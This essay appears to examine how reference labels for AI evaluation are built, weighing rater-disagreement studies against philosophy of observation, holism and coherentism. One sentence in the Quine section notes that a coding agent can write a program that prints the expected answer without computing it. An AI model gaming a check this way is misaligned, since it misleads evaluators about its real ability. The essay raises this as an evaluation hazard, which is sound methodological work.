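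That interpretation overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the case, so its residual also includes real differences in whether responses meet a criterion. Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes/no labels, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 60% of the variance. Leniency is still a minor factor, and excluding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

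Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a question raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians can evidently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing them would leave most of the disagreement in place.

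Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same raters judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. According to the fitted models, a typical rater disagreed with the consensus on about 18% of items but rejected only about 7% of their own labels. Raters therefore still stood by many of the labels that differed from the consensus.

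Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe this task better than a single truth does, but their figures only partly support this. In their model of which explanations raters accepted, differences in how strictly raters judged explanations contributed the most variance (1.16), while the items contributed 0.94. The tendency of particular pairs of raters to accept each other's reasoning, the closest of these measures to a shared standard, contributed 0.23. All the figures for raters are rough because there were only four raters.

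### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Four language models had each written 90 of the responses. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each response, and scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers looked for differences in the psychiatrists' standards by interviewing them as well as analysing their scores.

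The pooled reliability of a single psychiatrist's score was 0.269, so about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between the responses. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to 0.525, and a panel would need an estimated 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about responses on ADHD.

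Krippendorff's alpha was negative for four of the eight factors, but clearly below zero only for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", at −0.203. This factor concerns how clearly a response states the limits of the AI system. Jafari and colleagues class it under quality but consider it directly relevant to safety. Alpha fell below zero largely because psychiatrist A scored consistently higher than psychiatrist C, averaging 3.8 to C's 2.1. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, so C's scores barely varied.

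The interviews showed that raters A and C applied different standards. C gave a high score only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In a variance split, the steady gap between their scores looks as if one rater is just stricter, and an evaluator might subtract it as a bias.

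Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical orientations. Psychiatrist A prioritised avoiding harm, B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C emphasised the user's cultural context. This explanation fits the scores, but only one psychiatrist represented each orientation, so the effect of orientation cannot be separated from individual differences. Each psychiatrist also rated every response only once, so we don't know how consistently they would have scored the same response again.

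Averaging the scores would have hidden this disagreement. A gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Their average is 3, which suggests a middling response, although neither psychiatrist thought so. A developer who saw only the 3 would not learn that C wanted one specific sentence added. The same 3 could come from two psychiatrists who both found a response middling, and that response might need quite different changes.

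### When one rater sees two right answers

Even a single rater may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a sarcastic comment, depending on how one reads the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks hide this indeterminacy by making raters choose a single label.

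Suppose 40 of 100 raters label a comment toxic and 60 label it not toxic. The 40 may be sure that it is toxic and the 60 sure that it is not, or all 100 may consider both labels defensible, with 40 happening to pick "toxic". A moderator who wants to remove anything that people could reasonably call toxic needs to know which is true, because in the second case everyone agrees that the comment qualifies. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish the two cases unless the options include one for every combination of labels that a rater might find reasonable.

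Whether an evaluation allows more than one right answer affects which AI judge an evaluator picks. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices, where raters must pick one label, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a method that allows several acceptable labels. The human ratings were partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only single choices, so the researchers modelled which other labels people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions.

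They first recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. If that is not possible, raters can tick every label that could reasonably apply. An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both a forced choice and a tick-all-that-apply rating for a small sample of items. In the experiments, 100 such pairs were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with full information.

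### A model that beat its annotators

In 2020 researchers from Google, Stanford and Amazon released GoEmotions, 58,000 Reddit comments that people had tagged with 28 emotion categories. Kucharski reanalysed the dataset in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* In one comment, the writer expresses pleasure at something they had been awaiting since September. Five annotators each chose a different combination of emotions, including joy, relief and gratitude. The consensus version kept only tags that at least two people had chosen, which left "approval", a tag that three of the five had not chosen.

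Kucharski held out each annotator in turn and measured how well that person's tags matched the consensus. He used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tags and wrong ones. Most annotators scored poorly. A language model that the original team had trained on the consensus scored 0.46, higher than 87% of the annotators.

The model and the annotators were doing different tasks. Each annotator reported a personal reading of the comment, while the model learned to predict which tags would pass the two-person rule. Suppose 60% of people read each comment one way and 40% another, and the consensus is the majority view of a large panel. People who report their own reading will match the consensus 60% of the time. A model that always gives the popular reading will match it every time, even if it is no better at identifying what the writer felt. The score could not measure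 that ability because nobody had asked the writers. The model also did poorly at first on other emotion datasets and improved only after further training on their labels.

### Choosing a reference

A **majority vote** takes little effort and gives every item one label. It works well when raters are estimating the same thing and make independent mistakes. Kucharski recalls Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A consensus can also be the target itself. Traders used to forecast LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging banks' estimates, and for them that average was the correct answer.

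In adjudication, raters discuss their differences or a senior colleague decides. This helps when the disagreement comes from carelessness or missing knowledge. For example, a doctor who knows about a newer trial can show it to the others. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists. Longer discussion might have produced conformity, and an adjudicator would have had to ask someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Evaluators can limit the damage by keeping the original labels and recording the reason for any change.

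A third option is to keep the **distribution of labels**, for example by recording that 30% of raters called a comment toxic. An AI system can then be scored on how closely its own distribution matches. Developers can also send the most disputed items to a person for review, as Jafari and colleagues suggest. But the distribution describes only the raters who took part, and it includes their mistakes. It also doesn't settle whether a moderator should delete the comment.

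Estimating the distribution of opinion requires more raters per item. If 30% of people would call a comment toxic, the share in a sample of three raters will typically be off by about 26 percentage points. With 20 raters, the typical error is 10 points. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of two models using five sets of human ratings, and varied how a fixed budget was divided between items and raters. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that more items help most in matching the majority label, while more raters help most in capturing the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with a suitable metric, usually with more than ten raters per item, whereas many benchmarks use one to five.

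A follow-up suggests that this budget is too small. The first simulations treated the ratings of each item as independent, but in practice the same people rate many items and bring their habits to all of them. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 for one set of toxicity ratings. That difference was large, because the researchers simulated it by randomly altering 30% of the weaker model's responses. Telling apart two models of similar quality would take more ratings.

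The last option is to keep **separate references for separate groups**. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical framework before they start, so that it is clear which standard each score reflects. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to the psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Kucharski describes the smallest version, in which a company openly trains a model to copy one chosen expert. Group references need several raters per group, or one person's quirks will be mistaken for the group's shared view. They are also hard to apply to a general chatbot, because its developers don't know whether a given user is curious or in crisis.

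### Can a difference in standards excuse bad labels?

Once an evaluator accepts several references, anyone can defend a bad label as a point of view. Doctors who follow an outdated guideline agree with one another, give the same labels when they rate a case again, and can state their rule, so by those signs they are a group with its own standard. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable patterns of agreement do not prove that there are several valid answers. Raters may share a shortcut or the same training, and a split between two groups may only reflect a difference between experts and novices.

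A group should have to meet stricter conditions before it gets a reference of its own. Its members should give the same labels when they rate again without seeing their first ones, and they should state a rule that an outsider could apply with the same results. They should also still disagree with other groups once everyone has the same facts. The doctors with the outdated guideline fail this last condition, because they want to avoid harm as much as anyone does and lack only the newer trials. C's rule about disclaimers does better, because anyone can check whether a response reminds the user that it comes from an AI, and A and C had read the same responses. Evidence about how users react to such reminders might still change either psychiatrist's mind.

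Whether a response passes has one right answer under C's rule, and usually one under A's. The scores don't show which rule a chatbot should follow. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue that people construct every ground truth through choices that often go unreported. The choice of rule affects the psychiatrists' scores more than most such choices would, since nearly all the responses that satisfied A on boundaries fell short for C. Anyone who publishes such scores should therefore state which rule the raters applied.

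## Can direct observation supply a base that needs no theory?

The hospital can support its doctors' label by citing specialists, and support the specialists by citing published trials, but a critic can question each link in this chain. Philosophers call this the regress problem. The chain may never end, in which case nobody finishes justifying the label. It may run in a circle, as when the hospital trusts the specialists because they agree with the doctors. Otherwise, it must stop at a judgement that needs no support from any other.

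*Foundationalism* is the view that the chain of justification stops somewhere, and observation is the obvious place for it to stop. For example, researchers who doubt a satellite image of a forest go there and look at the trees. In the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to work out what a person gains from just looking, and whether it can justify anything else.

### Protocol sentences

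The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. They called records of observation "protocol sentences". One member, Rudolf Carnap, thought that such sentences need no verification and that scientists test everything else against them.

Otto Neurath disagreed in *Protocol Sentences* (1932). In his example of a complete record, an observer named Otto writes at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 he perceived a table in the room. Any part of this record can be wrong. Otto may have hallucinated the table, or he may have seen a bird, told himself so, and written "table" to amuse himself. Neurath also imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes that he saw nothing in the room but a table, and with his right, that he saw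 nothing but a bird. Scientists cannot accept both records, and nothing in either one shows which to drop.

Neurath argued that if scientists may discard a record because it contradicts another record, they may also discard one because it contradicts well-established laws. He compared science to a sorting machine built from accepted laws and records. When someone feeds in a record that contradicts them, a bell rings, and people must either replace the record or rebuild the machine. In his better-known image, scientists are sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it in dry dock.

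Moritz Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, accepted that written records are only hypotheses, since witnesses lie and printers make mistakes. But he thought Neurath's view left no difference between science and a consistent fairy tale. Schlick looked for certainty in momentary affirmations (*Konstatierungen*), such as "here now blue", made while observing. The words "here" and "now" have a meaning only while the speaker attends to what they point at, so she cannot understand the sentence without seeing that it is true. For the same reason, she cannot write it down. A written record such as "M. S. perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934" is a different sentence, and it may be false.

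Schlick himself concluded that nobody can build knowledge on affirmations, because they are gone as soon as the building starts. He placed them at the end of an inquiry, as when an astronomer predicts that a star will appear behind the cross-hairs of a telescope, looks, and sees it there. According to *Hidden Agendas*, Schlick's colleagues had given up on absolute certainty and rejected his assumption that people can compare a statement with a fact. Schlick saw no mystery in such a comparison, since a tourist makes one when he checks his guidebook in front of a cathedral.

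Someone writing an answer key does not need to settle this dispute. The key has to be stored so that other people can use it later, which rules out Schlick's affirmations because they cannot be stored. Schlick also agreed with Neurath that anything written down is open to doubt.

### What a simple report presupposes

In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, attacked what he called the "Myth of the Given". The Given is supposed to be a layer of facts that people know without inferring them and without needing to know anything else, and that serve as the final court of appeal for all other factual claims. Sellars argued that even a report as simple as "This is green" depends on other knowledge:

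1. The report has authority only if a listener can infer from it that something green is there.
2. That isn't enough for knowledge. People can infer the temperature from a thermometer, but the thermometer knows nothing.
3. To express knowledge, the speaker must also recognise the report's authority. She has to know that when she says "This is green" in normal light, her saying so is a reliable sign of something green.
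4. This is a general fact about her and her surroundings, so she cannot know by observation that the thing is green unless she knows other things too.

In Sellars's view, she just sees the colour without working it out from premises. But a judgement can be immediate and still depend on background knowledge.

This seems to start another regress. She presumably learned the general fact from earlier observations, and each of those would have required her to know it already. Sellars replied that as a child she only had to say the right words in the right circumstances, which did not yet count as knowledge. Now she can remember those occasions and use them as evidence for the general fact.

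The third step is the most disputed. Many philosophers hold that a reliable process can give people knowledge even if they have no idea that it is reliable, so a toddler can know that a ball is green. This objection does little to help an evaluator. Even if a doctor can know that an answer is safe without knowing how reliable she is, the hospital needs to know her reliability before it uses her labels as a reference, and it cannot learn that from the labels alone.

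Sellars wrote that general claims rest on observation reports, but that in another way the reports rest on general claims. He thought science is rational because scientists can question any claim, though not all claims at once.

### Theory-laden seeing

N. R. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, a book first published in 1958, extended the attack from reports to seeing itself. He describes two microbiologists looking at the same slide. One sees a Golgi body, which is a part of the cell, and the other sees a clot produced by bad staining. Looking harder does not help them, because they disagree about which staining techniques to trust. (Biologists now accept that the Golgi body is real, largely because electron microscopes showed it in the 1950s.)

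Hanson objected to the reply that both scientists see the same thing and interpret it differently, because people are not usually aware of seeing and interpreting as separate steps. A line drawing of a cube can look like a box seen from above and then suddenly like one seen from below, though the lines stay the same. The viewer is never halfway through an interpretation, as a historian may be halfway through interpreting a war.

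Hanson concluded that seeing is "theory-laden": what people already know shapes what they observe. Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) classes this as a weak and rather vague version of the thesis. Hanson's claim does not imply that people see whatever their theory predicts. Prior beliefs influence observation most when the thing seen is faint or ambiguous, like a stain on a slide.

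Hanson also conceded that when two people see different things, there is always a sense in which they see the same thing. He imagined two astronomers watching the dawn, Johannes Kepler, who thought that the earth moves, and Tycho Brahe, who thought that the sun does. Both would draw a bright disc on the horizon. The microbiologists could likewise agree on "a dark patch near the middle". But little follows from such descriptions. Two doctors can agree that a chatbot's reply contains the words "2,400 milligrams a day", but they need pharmacology to conclude that it is unsafe.

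### Quine's observation sentences

The American philosopher W. V. Quine is best known for holism, the thesis that evidence bears on a body of claims together. He still gave observation a special role, and he did so without claiming that it is certain or free of theory. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, defined an *observation sentence* by how witnesses react to it:

- It is true on some occasions and false on others, like "It's raining" and unlike "Men are mortal".
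- A witness agrees or disagrees at once, without investigating further.
- All competent speakers who witness the occasion give the same verdict.

Quine thought that observation sentences are theory-free when taken as a whole but theory-laden when taken word by word. A child can learn to say "There's water" as a single unit when she sees water, without knowing any theory. But the word "water" also occurs in chemistry, and because of this shared word an observation can count for or against a chemical theory.

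Observation enters science through sentences of the form "Whenever this happens, that happens". In Quine's example, geologists find an unfamiliar pink crystal, and one of them guesses its chemical composition. The guess, together with what they already know of chemistry, implies that whenever anyone heats the crystal above 180 °C, it will give off hydrogen sulfide. They test this by heating some and smelling for the gas. As with Schlick, the observation comes at the end, but here anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

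What counts as observable varies between groups. Chemists agree at once that hydrogen sulfide is escaping because they know the smell. For practical purposes, Quine let each community have its own observation sentences. Under his stricter standard, a sentence qualifies only if any witness who has working senses and knows the language would agree to it on the spot.

### Observation sentences about AI outputs

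| Sentence | Observation sentence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The program printed 7." | Yes | Anyone who can read the screen will agree. |
| "The reply names a dose of 2,400 milligrams." | Yes | Anyone who can read the reply will agree. |
| "The reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI." | Nearly | A few wordings will divide witnesses. |
| "The dose is above the official maximum." | No | Witnesses have to look up or remember the maximum. |
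| "This diagnosis is sound." | No | Witnesses need the patient's history and medical training, and may still disagree. |
| "There are eight prime numbers below 20." | No | It is true on every occasion, so there is nothing to witness. |

Suppose the program's task was to count the prime numbers below 20. Witnesses can see that it printed 7, but they need a calculation to know that the right answer is 8. An evaluator can observe what the AI system produced, but usually learns nothing about the reference that way.

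Background knowledge affects even simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives the example of a scene that looks exactly as if there were a rabbit in it when there is none. People who know about the trick will not agree that there is a rabbit, although their eyes receive the same light as everyone else's. The encyclopedia treats this as a complication for Quine rather than a refutation, because sentences like "There's a rabbit" are almost always true when a scene prompts people to agree to them. An evaluator of AI systems may have less reason to rely on appearances, because a coding agent can write a program that prints the expected number without calculating anything, and only someone who has read the code will know.

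Quine's more relaxed standard has a worse problem. "This dose is safe" is false, but it comes close to being an observation sentence among doctors who all trained under the outdated guideline, because they agree to it as soon as they read the reply. The stricter standard excludes it, since a person without medical training would agree only that the reply says "2,400 milligrams". But that standard also excludes nearly everything an evaluator wants to know.

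### Shared verdicts and shared stimulation

Quine wanted to explain how sentences connect with the senses. He used "stimulation" to mean the firing of a person's sensory receptors. In 1960 he assumed that two people with the same stimulation would give the same verdict on an observation sentence. He soon saw that two people have different receptors, arranged differently, so it is unclear what "the same stimulation" would mean.

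His eventual answer did not rely on it. People have their own standards for which scenes are alike, and natural selection has made these standards similar enough that a scene which prompts one witness to say "rabbit" usually prompts another to say the same. This explains why people tend to agree without identifying anything they are both responding to, so the verdict is all they demonstrably share.

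One proposed fix is to describe stimulation as the light, sound and chemicals within about a centimetre of a person's body. Anyone standing in the same place would then have nearly the same stimulation. This works for "It's cold" or "Rabbit", but it helps less with a chatbot's reply, because readers of the same text can react to different parts of it.

One doctor may label a reply unsafe because of the dose, and another because it never tells the patient to see a doctor. An AI judge may reject the same reply because it is short. All three agree on this reply, but they will disagree on one that has only one of these faults. An evaluator can look for such differences by changing one feature at a time. If she halves the dose and changes nothing else, she can see whose labels change. She learns more from this than from another count of agreement on unaltered replies.

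### The seesaw and the expert labels

If every useful label depends on some theory, it matters which theory that is. Stefan Riezler argued in *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (2014) that labels are useless for testing a theory if people have to assume that theory to produce them. He took his main example from the philosophy of physics.

According to the law of the lever, a seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. To test the law, a physicist seats two children so that they balance, measures their distances with a tape, and weighs them. If she can weigh them only on a balance, she has to assume the law of the lever to get their weights, so her test is circular.

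An invented case shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the ordinary law of the lever is false, and a seesaw balances when weight times the *square* of the distance is equal on both sides. Anna and Ben balance when they sit 1 metre and 1.5 metres from the pivot. The physicist can weigh them on a spring scale, which involves no lever, or on a sliding-weight scale, which has a counterweight on a long arm. The maker of the sliding-weight scale used the ordinary law to convert the counterweight's position into kilograms.

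| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pivot | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Weight on the spring scale | 36 kg | 16 kg |
| **Spring-scale weight × distance** | **36** | **24** |
| Weight on the sliding-weight scale | 24 kg | 16 kg |
| **Sliding-scale weight × distance** | **24** | **24** |

Anna, who weighs 36 kg, hangs half a metre from the pivot of the sliding-weight scale. In this world, the 16 kg counterweight balances her at 0.75 metres, because 36 × 0.5² = 16 × 0.75². The ordinary law converts that position into 16 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 24 kg. This false law passes the test perfectly with the sliding-weight scale but fails with the spring scale.

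Riezler goes too far in applying his argument to beam balances in general. On a balance with two equal arms, Anna would balance 36 kg of standard weights in either world, because equal weights at equal distances balance under both laws. Such a balance depends on only a small part of the law, so its measurements can be used to test the rest. A test is therefore worth more when its measurements rely on less of the theory being tested.

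Expert labels can have the same fault. Linguists add "not" to a sentence to distinguish what it presupposes from what it merely implies. Both "She stopped smoking" and "She did not stop smoking" presuppose that she used to smoke. Suppose experts label sentences with this test, and developers program the same test into a classifier. The classifier will score well, but Riezler points out that a high score shows only that people applied the experts' knowledge consistently. The risk is greatest when one person writes a grammar, labels sentences by choosing among the analyses it produces, and then designs the system that learns from the labels.

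Developers now seldom program such tests by hand, because models learn from examples, but the circle can still arise. A chatbot that learned medicine from textbooks containing the outdated guideline would get full marks from doctors who learned the same guideline, but its score would not be evidence that the guideline protects patients.

### Three ways out of the circle

Riezler's remedy is to obtain labels by a method that does not assume the theory under test, just as a spring scale measures weight without assuming the theory of the lever. He suggests three sources.

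Riezler would first ask people without expert training, who do not share the experts' unspoken assumptions. He thinks this removes the circle, because researchers cannot pass on technical terms directly and have to write instructions in ordinary words. But those instructions can still contain the theory. For example, "Add 'not' to the sentence and mark whether she still used to smoke" is the linguists' test in plain English. Lay people also cannot judge a drug dose, and crowds have assumptions of their own. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied on about 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and its makers kept the images on which enough workers agreed. Högberg and colleagues cite the criticism that this assumes people everywhere understand pictures in the same way.

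Another option is to measure how well a system helps with some outside task. In one study that Riezler cites, researchers tested parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, by how much they improved searches of biomedical articles. The parsers ranked differently than they had against experts' analyses, so those analyses were a poor guide to usefulness for searching. But someone still has to decide which articles are relevant to a search, and that judgement needs a reference too. Also, the best parser for searching may not be the best for translation.

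Riezler's last suggestion is to use material that people produced for their own purposes, such as published translations or film reviews with star ratings, which nobody wrote to fit a linguist's theory. But this material reflects the circumstances in which it was made, and later users often don't know what those were. Högberg and colleagues give several examples. Two hospitals may use the same diagnostic label differently. A popular dataset of mushrooms, based on a field guide, put species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, and its users can no longer tell which ones they were. In a set of public MRI scans, undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. Found data can also reintroduce the circularity, because many translations on the web are now machine-generated, so a new translation system may be graded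 against the output of an older one.

All of these sources depend on theory, just as the spring scale depends on a theory of springs. That theory could be wrong too, but it is unlikely to be wrong in exactly the way that would hide a mistake about levers. Evaluators can similarly choose labels whose likely errors differ from those of the system.

### Choices in every reference

Högberg and colleagues go further than Riezler, claiming that people construct every ground truth, even when the data come from instruments. Someone decides where and when to observe, what to record, which labels to allow and who assigns them, and different decisions would have produced a different reference.

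Högberg and colleagues give two examples from Mars. A catalogue of "fresh" impact craters included only those with images from before and after the impact. Some recent craters have no earlier image, so the catalogue probably counted them as not fresh, whatever they looked like. In another project, researchers trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. They then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either reference the right one without knowing what it will be used for. For example, people choosing a landing site have to decide which differences in terrain affect the rover.

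The second model could score higher without being better at identifying what is on Mars, because merging classes means that confusing two types that now share a label no longer counts as an error. If the two models were otherwise equally good, such confusions accounted for 18 of the first model's 26 percentage points of error. Having fewer classes also makes guessing easier. If the classes are equal in size, a random guess is right 7% of the time with 14 classes and 20% of the time with 5.

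Högberg and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that datasets simply represent natural facts, and they reply that different choices would have led to different datasets. The second is that experts are oracles or neutral sensors, and they reply that experts contradict one another and themselves. The third is that more data will solve the problem, and they reply that a larger dataset also results from choices. The fourth is that documenting all these choices is too much work, and they agree that it takes work but say that it is necessary.

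The reply that experts disagree is the weakest of these. Thermometers also give different readings, and physicists do not conclude that there is no temperature to measure. Disagreement shows that experts judge imperfectly, but it leaves open whether there is a fact for them to judge.

### Does "constructed" mean "not objective"?

Something can be both a human construction and an objective truth, although the title of the position paper contrasts the two. Researchers choose a question when they choose a set of labels, but the answer may still depend on what the ground on Mars is like. If one list of terrain types includes "rippled sand" and "smooth sand" and a shorter list has only "sand", the same patch of ground can have a correct label on each list, and the two labels do not contradict each other.

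The paper's own examples depend on this. Högberg and colleagues write that the crater catalogue probably missed some "genuinely fresh" impacts. That can be true only if the craters' ages do not depend on the catalogue. They also ask whether putting the unknown mushrooms in the "poisonous" class introduced errors. It did if any of those mushrooms are edible, regardless of how the dataset's makers classified them.

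Quine's idea of objectivity fits these cases better. He thought science is objective because different witnesses can check the same observation and reach the same verdict. A constructed reference can still meet this standard if the people who make it state their choices so that others can apply them. The position paper's advice to document these choices and compare several references for the same problem makes such checks easier.

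Sometimes, though, the choice settles both the question and the answer. For example, nobody could have found out which of the psychiatrists' rules about disclaimers was right by reading the responses more closely. A label such as "safe" involves both fact and judgement. Whether a dose damages the kidneys is a question of fact, and doctors can observe test results that bear on it. How much risk is acceptable, and whether a trial of younger patients applies to an older one, are judgements that observation can't settle. Any support for them has to come from other judgements.

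## Can a coherent body of judgements serve as the base instead?

The hospital cannot learn from observation how much risk is acceptable, but it can ask how well the label "safe" fits with everything else it accepts, including its other labels, the published trials and the opinions of other doctors. *Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by this kind of fit and need no base. If coherentists are right, a large body of judgements that support one another could serve as a reference even if no single judgement could. Evaluators already rely on a version of this idea when they accept an answer because several AI models agree on it.

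### Why a mismatch has several possible causes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, a physicist also needs assumptions about her instruments, the conditions and other laws. If the prediction fails, she knows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

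By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity by replacing Newton's law. In both cases, astronomers needed more evidence than the failed prediction to learn which assumption to give up.

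Duhem limited his thesis to physics, but Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended it to all knowledge. He rejected the idea that each meaningful statement can be translated by itself into statements about immediate experience. In his view, experience bears on all of a person's beliefs together. People can therefore continue to hold any statement true if they change enough of the others, and they could in principle revise even the laws of logic.

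The same reasoning applies when an AI output does not match the answer key. An evaluator usually concludes that the output is wrong, but only because she assumes that the key is right, the question has one right answer, and the grader compared the output with the key properly. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts flawed benchmark questions by which of these assumptions fails. In its example of a grading fault, the right answer is "$4.00" but the grader accepts only "4".

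| Possible fault | Example | A check that does not assume the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model adds two numbers wrongly | Redo the sum by another method |
| Key | Someone copied the wrong letter from the source | Look up the source |
| Question | It has two reasonable readings | Ask experts to answer it without seeing the key |
| Grader | It rejects "$4.00" | Have a person compare the two answers |

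As models improve, a larger share of mismatches comes from errors in the benchmark's answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a weak model is wrong on 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the key causes about 4% of the mismatches. For a strong model that is wrong on only 1% of questions, the key causes about 75%.

An output can also match the key and still be wrong, as when both follow the outdated painkiller guideline. If an evaluator reviews only a model's mismatches, the corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it.

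### Justification without a base

Laurence BonJour argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that people justify a whole system of beliefs at once, and that a single belief is justified by its place in the system. He was replying to the objection that supporting A with B, B with C and C with A seems to justify nothing. That objection, he said, assumes that support passes in a line from belief to belief. For a system to be coherent in his sense, its beliefs have to be consistent, explain one another and make one another probable.

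BonJour also required the system to treat many spontaneous beliefs as reliable, meaning those that occur to people when they look or listen. This allows new observations to conflict with beliefs already in the system. He argued that if a system meets this requirement and stays coherent for a long time, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. He gave up coherentism in the 1990s.

Donald Davidson, in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), wrote that only another belief can be a reason for holding a belief. A sensation can cause a doctor to believe that a rash is red, but it is not a premise she reasons from. Davidson also argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. An interpreter works out what people believe by linking their beliefs to whatever usually causes them, and could not interpret someone who was wrong about nearly everything. Even if this argument works,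 it helps an evaluator little, because a doctor can have thousands of true beliefs about tablets and patients and still be wrong about one dose.

The standard objection is that a consistent system can be wholly false, as Schlick said of a consistent fairy tale. For example, reversing every answer in the key to a quiz about which of two numbers is larger makes every answer wrong. The reversed key accepts "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and rejects "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". But it never accepts both a claim and its opposite, and if it ranks one number above a second and the second above a third, it also ranks the first above the third. It passes every such consistency check that the correct key passes.

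*JevBench* (2026) scores models on whether their answers to related questions fit together. A model that ignores the question and treats all the options as equally likely scores 89.4 for coherence, higher than any model in the comparison, although its accuracy of 39.8% is no better than chance.

In *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), Susan Haack proposed that beliefs are justified by both experience and mutual support. She compared knowledge to a crossword in which the clues stand for experience and the crossing entries for other beliefs. How reasonable an entry is depends on how well it fits its clue and the entries that cross it, how reasonable those entries are without it, and how much of the grid the solver has filled in. A solver who uses 2 down to support 4 across therefore has to judge 2 down without relying on 4 across.

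Some philosophers reply that Haack's view is a mild form of foundationalism because experience directly supports some entries. It still suits the hospital's problem better than pure coherentism. The reversed quiz key would fail at the first clue, because anyone can count out 61 and 72 beans. Haack's view also explains what is wrong when the doctors and the specialists only vouch for each other.

### When agreement is evidence

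Suppose three judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the correct answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If the judges err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. They therefore agree on 52% of questions, and when they agree they are right with probability 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.985. If they always err together, they agree on every question, and the probability that they are right stays at 0.80.

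Real panels usually fall somewhere between fully independent judges and judges who all rely on the same source. In a simple model, all the judges use one common source for some share of the questions, such as a textbook that is right 80% of the time, and judge the rest independently.

| Share of questions with a common source | Chance of being right when 3 judges agree | Chance of being right when 12 judges agree |
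|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.985 | above 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.952 | 0.876 |
| 25% | 0.913 | 0.834 |
| 50% | 0.863 | 0.813 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 |

In the middle rows, a unanimous panel of twelve is less trustworthy than a unanimous panel of three. Twelve independent judges of this quality would all be right only 7% of the time, so when all twelve agree, they have probably used the common source. A larger panel helps only if its members judge independently.

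These figures assume even odds at the start, but an answer key is usually right. Suppose 3% of a key's answers are wrong and the three judges all contradict it. If the judges err independently, the chance that the key is wrong is (0.03 × 0.512) / (0.03 × 0.512 + 0.97 × 0.008), or 66%. If they always err together, the chance is 11%.

### No measure of coherence guarantees truth

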